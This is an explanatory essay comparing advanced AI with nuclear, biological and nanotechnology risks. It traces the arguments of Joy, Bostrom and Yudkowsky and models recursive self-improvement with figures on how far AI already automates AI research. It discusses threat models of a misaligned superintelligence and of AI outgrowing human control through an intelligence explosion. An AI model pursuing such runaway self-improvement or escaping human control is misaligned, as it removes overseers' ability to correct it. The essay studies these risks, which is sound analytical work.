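# Advanced AI compared with other dangerous technologies, and the race to build it first

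## Where the comparison comes from

Some scientists and philosophers regard several technologies as possible causes of human extinction, mainly advanced artificial intelligence, nuclear weapons, engineered disease and nanotechnology (building materials and machines molecule by molecule). Much of the vocabulary for comparing these dangers comes from a few texts published between 2000 and 2002 by the computer engineer Bill Joy, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. None of them had an advanced AI system to study, so they argued from the trend in computer hardware, the history of the atomic bomb and their own views of what intelligence is.

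### Self-replication as a common danger

*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) appeared in the magazine *Wired* in April 2000, when Joy was chief scientist at the computer maker Sun Microsystems. He did not oppose technology in general. He had written software that grew into the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, and had helped design several microprocessors. Joy grouped genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (including intelligent machines) because he thought engineered organisms, molecular machines and robots could all copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, but a replicator that escapes can keep multiplying after its makers have lost control of it. In the extreme case for nanotechnology, called "gray goo", a swarm of tiny machines would outcompete living things and reduce the biosphere to dust within days.

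Joy also thought the newer technologies would let a small group with the right knowledge cause mass destruction. Building nuclear weapons had required, at least for a time, rare raw materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes had tended to need large-scale activity. He expected the newer technologies to need none of these. Governments had also developed the older weapons largely in their own laboratories for military ends, whereas companies were developing the newer technologies for profit, so inspectors could not clearly separate civil from military work.

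Joy's case was thinner on intelligent machines. He estimated that by 2030 people would be able to build computers a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which he thought would be enough to match human computing power. He thought it would then be a small step from an intelligent robot to one that could make evolved copies of itself. But an intelligent machine also needs the right software, and Joy admitted that he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine when he worked on software and microprocessors. He also wrote mostly about copying, and gave little attention to the possibility that an AI system might design a better successor.

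Joy's remedy was relinquishment: people should limit the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He settled on this after rejecting defensive shields, which he argued would be at least as dangerous as the things they guarded against, since an artificial immune system for the biosphere might attack the biosphere. He cited as precedents the United States' unilateral decision to stop developing biological weapons and the international conventions of 1972 and 1993 on biological and chemical weapons. These support him less than he wished, because the treaties dealt with weapons, while Joy conceded that the new technologies were far more commercial than military and that verifying their relinquishment would require inspection on an unprecedented scale. He also feared an arms race over them, which he called "perhaps the greatest risk"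 because such a race is very hard to end once it has begun.

### Existential risk

Joy wrote about extinction without a settled term for the class of dangers he had in mind, and Bostrom (2002) supplied one in *Existential Risks*. He sorted risks by how many people they affect (scope) and how badly each person suffers (intensity). A car theft is personal and endurable, while a fatal crash is personal and terminal. Genocide is terminal for a whole people but local in scope. The thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

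The second half of that definition covers anything that would permanently block humanity's development, however many people survived. The first half is also stricter than everyday usage. Bostrom excluded a world war fought with conventional weapons because humanity could eventually recover from it, though it would be horrible.

Bostrom used probability in a subjective sense. In his sense, a risk exists whenever people cannot rule out the bad outcome given what they know at the time. Some of the physicists who built the first atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Later understanding showed that this was impossible, but Bostrom still called the first detonation the earliest human-made existential risk. By the same standard, AI can pose an existential risk before anyone has shown that the feared system is possible, and the term does not indicate how large the risk is.

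Bostrom called disasters that cause extinction fairly suddenly, by accident or by design, "bangs", and he listed eleven in rough order of probability. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, followed by nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which, he argued, humans might be living. Badly programmed superintelligence was fourth. He used "superintelligence" to mean an entity with an enormous intellectual advantage over people, and his example was a machine that, given a mathematical problem, turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator to solve it. Genetically engineered disease was fifth, accidental gray goo sixth and asteroid impact tenth.

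Bostrom offered the order as a starting point for discussion and attached no numbers to it, so fourth place is one philosopher's judgement at the time. The example is more useful than the rank because it shows how harm can come from a mistaken goal in a system capable enough to achieve it. The machine does not have to copy itself, as Joy's dangers do, or wish anyone harm.

### Friendly, unfriendly and aligned

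*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) is a near-book-length work about that kind of mistake, written for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It uses "Friendly AI", with a capital F, for AI that benefits people and does not harm them, once it has advanced far enough to make plans in the real world. The definition concerns behaviour, so an AI could be Friendly without having anything like the human instinct for friendship.

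It also applies at every later level of ability. Yudkowsky expected AI systems to quickly surpass the human level by a wide margin, partly because they could improve themselves. A method that worked only while the system was weak, or only while it believed something false, would therefore eventually fail. He also thought it prudent to assume that people could not hold such a system back by force.

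He left the meaning of benefit and harm partly to common understanding. A Friendly AI does what a person asks so long as this hurts nobody else, and it causes no involuntary pain or death. Hard cases remain, including one he raised himself, in which a doctor gives a lethal injection to a terminally ill patient at the patient's informed request. He answered the charge of vagueness by saying that nearly everyone agrees an AI should not exterminate the human species, so designers have at least one definite target.

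His glossary defines an "unFriendly" AI as one built without Friendly design principles or one whose Friendliness has failed catastrophically. Neither case involves malice. The definition conflates how people built a system with how it behaves, so an AI that had never hurt anyone would count as unFriendly if its makers had ignored the principles, which were largely his own.

Researchers have since replaced the term with "aligned" and "misaligned". According to the timeline in *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the newer word comes from the phrase "the value alignment problem" in a November 2014 essay by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and Yudkowsky adopted it in 2015. Some writers call a system aligned when it produces good outcomes for humanity, which is close to what "Friendly" meant, while others call it aligned when it tries to do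 what its developer or user intends. In this narrower sense, a system that helped its owner commit a massacre would be aligned but plainly unFriendly. The plainer terms "safe AI" and "unsafe AI" describe advanced AI that does or does not reliably act as people would want, without tying the discussion to one theory of how to build it.

### Choosing between risks

*Creating Friendly AI* is mostly about design, but it closes its main argument with a chapter on policy. Yudkowsky began there from the premise that society never stands still or goes back, so that the practical choice is which changes to bring about first. He then made four comparisons:

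- **Other technologies.** Success with Friendly AI would reduce the danger from nanotechnology more than success with nanotechnology would reduce the danger from AI, so Friendly AI should come first.
- **Computing power.** Faster computers make AI easier to build without making it obviously easier to build a Friendly one, so waiting does not help.
- **Unfriendly AI.** Making an AI Friendly should add little to the work of building it, so a careless project should gain no great advantage in speed unless computing power becomes extremely plentiful.
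- **Public awareness.** Informed approval would speed up AI relative to other dangerous technologies and spread concern for Friendliness, while a public panic would hinder that work and leave computers improving much as before.

He concluded that people should support the technology they want developed first, and rejected both regulation and the relinquishment Joy had proposed.

AI researchers now call the resource in the second comparison "compute", meaning the computing capacity that developers use to train and run AI systems. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, which summarizes an assessment by more than 100 experts, reports that computing power has grown exponentially since 2012.

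Lawmakers also use compute to identify frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful AI models of their day. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) explains that California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, applies to companies whose models took more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train. Yudkowsky estimated that a chip in March 2001 performed around a billion operations a second. At that rate, one chip would need about three billion years to reach California's threshold. He worried that AI would eventually come within reach of a lone hacker in a basement, but for now only organisations that can pay for very large numbers of chips can train frontier models.

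The chapter also contains a small calculation that explains much of Yudkowsky's impatience with Joy. Suppose that people must choose between two courses. One carries a certain 20% existential risk. The other offers a 5% chance of avoiding existential risk altogether and a 95% chance of ending up with a risk of 90%. Someone who finds every existential risk equally unacceptable may prefer the second course, because it alone holds out the hope of complete safety. The total risk on that course is

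0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 0% = 85.5%,

which is more than four times the 20% on the first. Humanity's chance of coming through falls from 80% to 14.5%.

The same arithmetic shows how likely the gamble would have to be to succeed. If *p* is the chance of avoiding the risk altogether, the gamble leaves a total risk of (1 − *p*) × 90%, which is below 20% only when *p* exceeds about 78%. A plan for avoiding all danger can therefore be worth trying, but when failure is so dangerous, only if the plan will probably work.

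Yudkowsky made the figures up to illustrate an error of reasoning, so they cannot settle the dispute over relinquishment. Joy could have accepted every step of the argument and disputed the numbers. If a failed attempt at relinquishment left a risk of 25% instead of 90%, the attempt would need only slightly more than a 20% chance of success to beat the 20% risk of building AI carefully. Joy could also have denied that building AI carefully carries a risk as low as 20%. Yudkowsky thought a failed attempt would be dangerous because he expected a ban to stop the law-abiding and leave the field to states or groups that cared less about safety. He did not estimate how much worse that would make things, and the comparison depends on that amount.

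Joy and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what kind of technology AI is. Joy saw it as one of a family of technologies that copy themselves, and thought experience with weapons treaties could guide people in handling all of them. Yudkowsky thought AI was different because people could give it something like a conscience, and because a Friendly AI would help them with every later danger. He also expected AI to improve itself, which would be another difference, since bombs and viruses can't do research on better versions of themselves. Their disagreement leaves open whether AI is different in kind from other dangerous technologies or only a faster and less familiar case of the same problem.

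Both men also saw that the danger depends on how developers behave towards one another. Joy feared an arms race, and Yudkowsky conceded that, with enough computing power, a project that "cheated" on Friendliness would finish ahead of the rest. If AI is different from other dangerous technologies, does that make being first so valuable that careful developers have to cut corners to keep up with careless ones?

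## How self-amplification works in bombs, microbes, replicating machines and AI

A process amplifies itself when its output raises its own rate. Neutrons from one splitting atom split others, and people who catch an infection pass it on. AI would amplify itself if AI systems did the research that leads to better AI systems. Joy was thinking of self-amplification through copying and Yudkowsky of self-amplification through improvement, and these processes have different limits.

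### Fission

When a neutron hits a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus can split, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons. Some neutrons escape from the material or are absorbed by atoms that do not split. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. If *k* is below 1, each generation of fissions is smaller than the last and the chain dies out. If *k* is exactly 1, the reaction runs at a steady rate, as in a power station, and above 1 it grows exponentially.

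The physicist Enrico Fermi and his colleagues started the first artificial chain reaction that could sustain itself in Chicago in December 1942, in a pile of graphite blocks and uranium. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter that appeared in a book on global catastrophes in 2008, retold the episode as a lesson about AI. The pile reached a *k* of 1.0006. At that value, the number of generations it takes for the reaction to double is

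ln 2 / ln 1.0006 ≈ 1,155.

Those 1,155 generations took about two minutes because a few of the neutrons arrive late. Most, called prompt neutrons, leave the nucleus at once and cause the next fission within about a ten-thousandth of a second. Fewer than 1% come from radioactive fragments that decay some ten seconds later on average, and these stretch the average generation to about a tenth of a second. The prompt neutrons alone gave the pile a *k* of about 0.994, so the reaction could grow only as fast as the late ones arrived. If the prompt neutrons alone had given it a *k* of 1.0006, its output would have doubled roughly every tenth of a second, too fast for anyone to react. The slower growth left the operators time to push the control rods back in, which they had to do because an hour of two-minute doublings would have multiplied the output about a billion times.

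A bomb's designers bring the material together so that *k* is well above 1 on prompt neutrons alone, without the late ones. If *k* is 2, so that each fission causes two more, and a generation lasts a hundred-millionth of a second, 80 generations split about 10²⁴ nuclei, roughly half a kilogram of uranium, in less than a microsecond. The heat then blows the core apart, neutrons escape through the thinning material, and *k* drops below 1. The chain reaction dies out, often with most of the fuel unused.

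Yudkowsky used the pile to argue that slow research on AI does not imply a slow AI. Physicists took years to raise *k* to 1, but the speed of the reaction did not depend on how long their research had taken. He suggested that an AI would gradually stop improving if each of its self-improvements triggered 0.9994 further improvements on average, and would take off if each triggered 1.0006. The comparison is loose, because a count of improvements ignores how large they are and how hard the next ones are to find.

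### Epidemics

In an epidemic, the pathogen multiplies by infecting susceptible people, who are its fuel. The reproduction number, *R*, is the average number of people each infected person infects. Epidemiologists call it *R*₀ at the start, when nobody is immune. With an *R*₀ of 3, one case leads to three new cases, then nine, and about 59,000 in the tenth generation. *R*₀ depends on how people live as well as on the pathogen, so the same virus can have a different *R*₀ in a city than in a scattered rural population.

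An epidemic slows as it runs out of people to infect. If a share *s* of the population is still susceptible, then *R* = *R*₀ × *s*, and with an *R*₀ of 3 the number of new cases starts to fall once two thirds of people have become immune. The many people who are infectious at that point still infect others, so in the simplest model, in which everyone mixes evenly and nobody changes their behaviour, about 94% of the population catches the disease before it dies out. Vaccination lowers *s* without anyone falling ill, and isolation lowers the number of contacts. A generation usually lasts days, so people have far longer to respond than they do with a bomb, but they have no way to act on every case at once, as control rods do on the chain reaction in a reactor.

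Pathogens also change as they spread. A mutation can make a virus more contagious or let it infect people who were immune to earlier strains, which raises *R* during an epidemic. This is a weak kind of improvement, since mutations are random and selection favours whatever spreads, whether or not it does more harm. Someone who engineered a pathogen could give it a high *R*₀ from the start, but the infections would not make the engineer any better at designing the next one.

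### Replicating machines

The engineer Eric Drexler described a mechanical version of self-amplification in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986). He imagined a machine, small enough to build with individual molecules, that floats in a bottle of chemicals and copies itself in a thousand seconds. After ten hours and 36 doublings, one machine would become about 68 billion. If the doubling continued, the machines would outweigh the Earth in less than two days, but Drexler noted that the chemicals would run out long before then.

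The growth therefore stops where the right raw materials and energy run out. To become the "gray goo" that worried Joy, a replicator would have to feed on ordinary living matter and work in the open, which would make it much harder to design than one that works in a bottle of prepared chemicals. In 2004 Drexler and the nanotechnology researcher Chris Phoenix argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* that industry would have no use for such a replicator. A factory the size of a desktop appliance could hold molecular machinery fixed in place, take in special feedstock and make products, including the parts of another factory. Output could still grow exponentially, but the machines could not move about, live off natural resources or mutate.

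Drexler and Phoenix accepted that someone could deliberately build a runaway replicator, though with great difficulty and for little gain, and they wanted governments to prohibit it. They worried more about the weapons that molecular factories could make. Their argument makes an accident of the kind Joy feared look unlikely, but it is less reassuring about malice. Fermi's team could count neutrons, but Drexler and Phoenix were reasoning about designs on paper, and nobody has yet built either the factory or the replicator.

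### Good's argument

Nuclear chain reactions, microbes and replicating machines all grow by producing more of the same thing. The billionth neutron is no better at splitting uranium than the first, and Drexler's last replicator, like his first, needs a thousand seconds to copy itself. At best, the doubling time stays constant, and it lengthens as resources run low. Viruses do mutate, but only as a side effect of copying.

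Software can grow by copying too. Training an AI model takes far more computation than running one copy of it. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) estimated that the chips needed to train a leading model at that time could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies. Copying stops when the chips are full. But if the copies do research and find a way to run on half the computation, the same chips can run twice as many. Further research may also make each copy more capable.

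In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of these activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He concluded that people would then need to invent nothing more, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

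Good's premises show that such a machine could design a better one, but they leave open how much better, and how much work the next step would take. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find as research advances, or if some other input runs short. Yudkowsky also came to treat the matter as unsettled. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) lists as an open question the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intelligent a mind becomes by using its intelligence to improve itself.

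### Why improvement can speed up or fizzle out

Eth and Davidson illustrate the answer with a toy model. One AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to halve the computation it needs. After two months, the same chips can run two systems. If the easy ideas are then gone and the next doubling takes six papers, the two systems need three months to write them. If the doubling after that takes 18 papers, the four systems then running need four and a half months. Progress is slowing down even though the number of systems keeps doubling.

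Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers. The two systems finish in a month and a half. If each later doubling also takes one and a half times as many papers as the one before, each doubling takes less time than the last, and any number of them would fit into eight months. The systems in this model become cheaper to run but no smarter. Progress speeds up whenever the work needed for each doubling grows by less than a factor of two from one to the next.

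Economists summarize this with a single number, *r*, the number of times software capability doubles when the cumulative research on it doubles. An improvement counts as a doubling if it is worth as much to research as running twice as many copies. Each doubling of capability then requires cumulative research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so the work needed for one doubling is also 2^(1/*r*) times the work needed for the last. If AI systems do all the research, a doubling of capability also doubles the speed of that work. Each doubling therefore takes

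2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the previous one.

With *r* = 1.2 the factor is about 0.89, so each doubling takes less time than the last. The total time for all the doublings is 1/(1 − 0.89), or about 9, times the first interval. The equation therefore allows endless doublings in a finite time, but in reality a physical limit would stop the process first. With *r* = 0.8 the factor is about 1.19, so each doubling takes longer than the last and progress keeps slowing. The table shows both cases, assuming the first doubling takes 30 days.

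| Doublings | Gain in capability | Days needed if *r* = 1.2 | Days needed if *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 30 | 30 |
| 3 | 8 times | 81 | 108 |
| 6 | 64 times | 137 | 290 |
| 10 | about 1,000 times | 188 | 738 |
| 20 | about 1 million times | 248 | about 4,900 |

The two cases would be hard to tell apart in the first three months. They separate completely later, but how much this matters depends on how far software can improve. If it could improve only a thousandfold on fixed hardware, one path would reach that limit in about six months and the other in about two years, and both would be alarmingly fast. The model in Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* therefore also includes the initial speed-up from automation and the distance to the limits of software.

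The value 1 also means something different for *r* than for *k*. A chain reaction dies out when *k* is below 1 and holds steady when *k* equals 1. AI capability grows exponentially when *r* equals 1, and it still grows when *r* is below 1, but each doubling takes longer than the last. Researchers call this slowing case a "fizzle", yet with *r* = 0.8 and a first doubling of 30 days, capability would rise more than a hundredfold in the first year.

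### Estimates of r

Before AI takes over the work, researchers can estimate *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson put the typical gain in efficiency at 28% a year and the growth in research effort at about 7%, which gives an *r* of around 4. They advise great caution with that figure because they inferred research effort from the number of programmers and computer science degrees in the United States. Their figures for particular fields come from the research group Epoch AI.

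Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, focused on the computing power needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance, because that determines how many automated researchers a given stock of chips can supply. He estimated that this kind of efficiency improved about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the first growth rate is 1.07 times the second. The last column below uses the central estimates to show the factor by which each doubling would lengthen or shorten if AI did all the research.

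| What the estimate covers | *r* | Source | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | Eth and Davidson | 1.19 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimization) | 1.1 | Eth and Davidson | 0.94 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) | Eth and Davidson | 0.82 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | Eth and Davidson | 0.61 |
| Language models | 1.89 (1.07 to 3.21) | Tadepalli, from earlier work | 0.72 |
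| AI software overall | 1.2 (0.4 to 3.6) | Davidson and Houlden | 0.89 |
| Cost of running AI models | 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52) | Tadepalli | 0.96 |

Most central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values both above and below 1. At the low end of Davidson and Houlden's range, each doubling would take almost three times as long as the last, and at the high end about 0.6 times as long. Eth and Davidson's best guess of 1 to 4 includes an allowance for new capabilities, which measures of efficiency miss. They estimated this allowance, which could double the figure, by judgement instead of measuring it.

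Using a single *r* also assumes that many weak researchers can substitute for one strong researcher. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. His own model splits research into tasks and separately tracks the share of tasks that AI can do at all and the amount of work a chip does on those tasks. If only the work per chip increases, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. If AI can do more tasks but the work per chip stays the same, the same chips have to cover more work and no new automated researchers appear.

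In Tadepalli's model, self-sustaining acceleration requires both quantities to grow fast enough. He ran the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the published ranges, and both conditions held in 49% of the runs. He warns that this figure reflects only how widely the published estimates vary, not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The more robust finding is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the runs.

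Tadepalli calculated how the process would behave in the long run. Cunningham and colleagues used a common index of model capability to ask whether the loop already sustains itself. They roughly estimate that for this to happen, a one-point rise on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents arrived, a one-point rise has made it about 9% more productive. They believe this figure is increasing, so it may soon reach the threshold.

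### Whether computing power would hold back the loop

Every estimate above comes from a period when researchers' computing power grew each year. They use it to test ideas, often by training a model and seeing whether it improves. If AI systems produced many more ideas but the number of chips stayed the same, the ideas might have to wait to be tested. Tadepalli leaves these experiments out of his model but calls them one of the biggest potential obstacles.

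Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, reframed this objection as a question of how readily thinking can replace computation in research, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, enough thinking can make up for scarce computing power, and an explosion requires the usual condition that *r* exceeds 1. If σ is below 1, the fixed stock of chips eventually caps research, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then be possible only if past discoveries made new ones so much easier that a fixed team of human researchers could have set it off alone, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

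Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, a measure of how easily computing and labour can replace each other, from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If the two are easy to swap, a firm should buy much more computing per employee when computing gets cheaper relative to wages. This method put σ at 2.58, which favours an intelligence explosion. They then counted experiments close in size to the largest current models, instead of raw computing power, because such experiments become more expensive as the models grow. This put σ at about zero, which means that extra thinking would achieve nothing without more experiments.

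We cannot tell from the data which of these versions is right. There are only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every firm always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, which makes the estimate near zero especially fragile. The favourable estimate also has a weakness, because when they priced computing differently as a check, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the value at which the prediction changes. The paper is useful mainly because it shows what someone would have to measure to find out which version is right.

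Eth and Davidson had already considered the objection and gave several replies:

- More efficient software makes each experiment cheaper, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them.
- Researchers can test an idea on a small model and extrapolate. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.
- A large supply of AI labour could catch bugs before an experiment starts, choose better experiments and stop each one as soon as the result is clear.
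- Some improvements, such as better prompts or better tools around a model, need little computing power to test.

In Whitfill and Wu's second model, experiments that need less compute would not help by themselves. Developers would use the same efficiency gain to make their best models stronger, so an experiment near the frontier would take up the same share of the chips as before. Extrapolating from small models with a fixed amount of skill would not be enough either. A team that can always learn from experiments a thousandth of the full size can run a thousand times as many, but that multiple does not grow. AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments. The GPT-4 result shows that developers can predict how a known method will perform at a larger scale, which is easier than identifying which new ideas will still work there.

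Eth and Davidson lowered their estimate of *r* to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware because of this objection. Some past discoveries may also have been easy only because nobody had worked at that scale before, and there would be no more of these if hardware stayed constant.

Training takes time as well as chips. The most powerful models have needed months of continuous computation, and an AI system that must wait months for its successor cannot improve every few days. Developers could shorten the wait by using part of each efficiency gain to train faster. With a thirtyfold gain, they could finish a training run in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left for making the model stronger. If each run is somewhat shorter than the last, training time delays the acceleration but does not prevent it, assuming the gains stay large enough to allow both shorter runs and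 stronger models.

Besides this software loop, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, describe one in which AI designs better chips and another in which AI and robots build more of them. They guess that, if people do nothing to slow the loops down, the chance of each sustaining acceleration by itself is about 50% for software, 65% for chip design and 80% for chip production. Chip design has better odds than software because chips have improved quickly relative to the research put into them, with an *r* of about 5 in recent years. Chip production has the best odds because robots can build more robots, which makes it the loop most like Drexler's replicators, but it can go no faster than construction allows. A shortage of computing power might therefore turn a software explosion lasting months into a slower industrial one.

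### A difference of kind or of degree

Yudkowsky's chapter places AI in a category of its own, apart from progress in medicine, manufacturing and energy. "Sufficiently tall skyscrapers don't potentially start doing their own engineering," he wrote. But skyscrapers are a favorable example for his argument, because some other technologies do contribute to their own production. Engineers use computers to design better computer chips, and early steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal. Cunningham and colleagues observe that most technologies are arguably part of some feedback loop, and that AI has been part of one for a long time. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the loop has been too weak to sustain growth without more and more researchers.

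Accelerating growth has happened before. Davidson and colleagues recount that the world's population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and that the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people meant more farmers, but also more people thinking of better ways to farm, so food production more than doubled when the population did. Population growth has slowed since the 1960s, even though food had not run out, because richer families chose to have fewer children and extra output stopped leading to extra people. An AI loop could fail in a similar way, for example if its owners preferred to sell computing power to customers instead of using it for research.

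AI differs in kind from bombs, epidemics and replicators. Those processes copy something at a rate that stays the same or falls as they run out of fuel, except when a chance mutation speeds them up, whereas AI research could raise its own rate. AI differs from technology in general only in degree, because people still do part of the research. In Tadepalli's model, their share shrinks gradually but never reaches zero. Acceleration in the model depends on how fast that share shrinks and how fast efficiency grows, and it can begin before AI has taken over all of the research.

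A difference of degree can still have drastic results near a threshold. Fermi's team counted neutrons as they added each layer of the pile, so they could predict which layer would bring *k* to 1. Nobody can yet make such a prediction for *r*. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient, how they divide their research budgets between people and computing, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI.

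## How much AI already speeds up its own development

AI companies began to publish some of this information in 2026. It bears on three separate claims: that AI is doing more of the work of AI research, that research is going faster as a result, and that the speed-up is feeding itself, so that progress would keep accelerating even if developers stopped adding people and chips. Each claim could be true without the one after it. If AI mostly does work that nobody would otherwise have done, its share of the work rises but research goes no faster. If AI makes every researcher twice as productive and then helps no further, research speeds up once and stays at the new pace.

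### How much of the work AI does

The broadest figure comes from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports the company's finding that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means AL4 on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, AI either led or did large parts under close human direction. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked at AL5.

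Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to do the rating. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledged that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risk and that there is no standard method. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its employees.

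Even an accurate figure for AI's share of the work would measure activity, not progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes an engineer who had Claude make more than 800 fixes to reduce a class of errors. The engineer thought a person would have needed four years, so without Claude the work would probably not have happened. Suppose people do 100 units of research work and AI adds 35 units that would otherwise not have been done. AI's share is then 35/135, or 26%, but the original 100 units take as long as before.

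OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. (An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, running code and using other tools itself.) Before June, agents had been working fewer hours in total than humans. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

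Over the preceding six months, people still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged success, and OpenAI excluded cases with uncertain outcomes. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. The word "intern" is therefore fair, as long as it implies supervision. Both companies' figures support the claim that AI does much more of the work than it did at the start of 2026, mainly in building, running and repairing things.

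### What agents can do on their own

Anthropic tests each new model by giving it the same code, which trains a small AI system, and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so the result doesn't mean that real training runs have become 52 times faster. The comparisons between models and with a skilled person are more informative.

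In another experiment, Anthropic's agents studied whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

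It is harder to score how well models choose what to do next. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had gone off course, showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session had ended, compared the models' suggestions with what the researcher did. It judged the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 to be better 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it judged the models' suggestions to be better only about 20% of the time. The models are improving at this, but the test does not show that they have better judgement than researchers.

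Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on a task with no score to improve. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model is given data unlike its training data. The agents had six days, $3,000 worth of access to the model and a separate budget for chips. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

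The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing failing machines. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. But the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started from hypotheses much like the authors' own, but dropped them after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five hours. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults the authors later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing direction. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

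Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and they may have preferred their own approach. Another run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, failed in nearly all the same ways, so the failures do not seem specific to one model. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models.

This weakness matters more if progress in AI relies heavily on open-ended research, and Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much it does. Anthropic argues that ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart, and that in between researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks and fix it. If that is right, agents that are good at engineering but poor at open-ended research could still do most of the work that advances the field, while people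 decide which problems matter and when to give up on an approach.

### Whether research goes faster

Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures lines of code without accounting for their quality.

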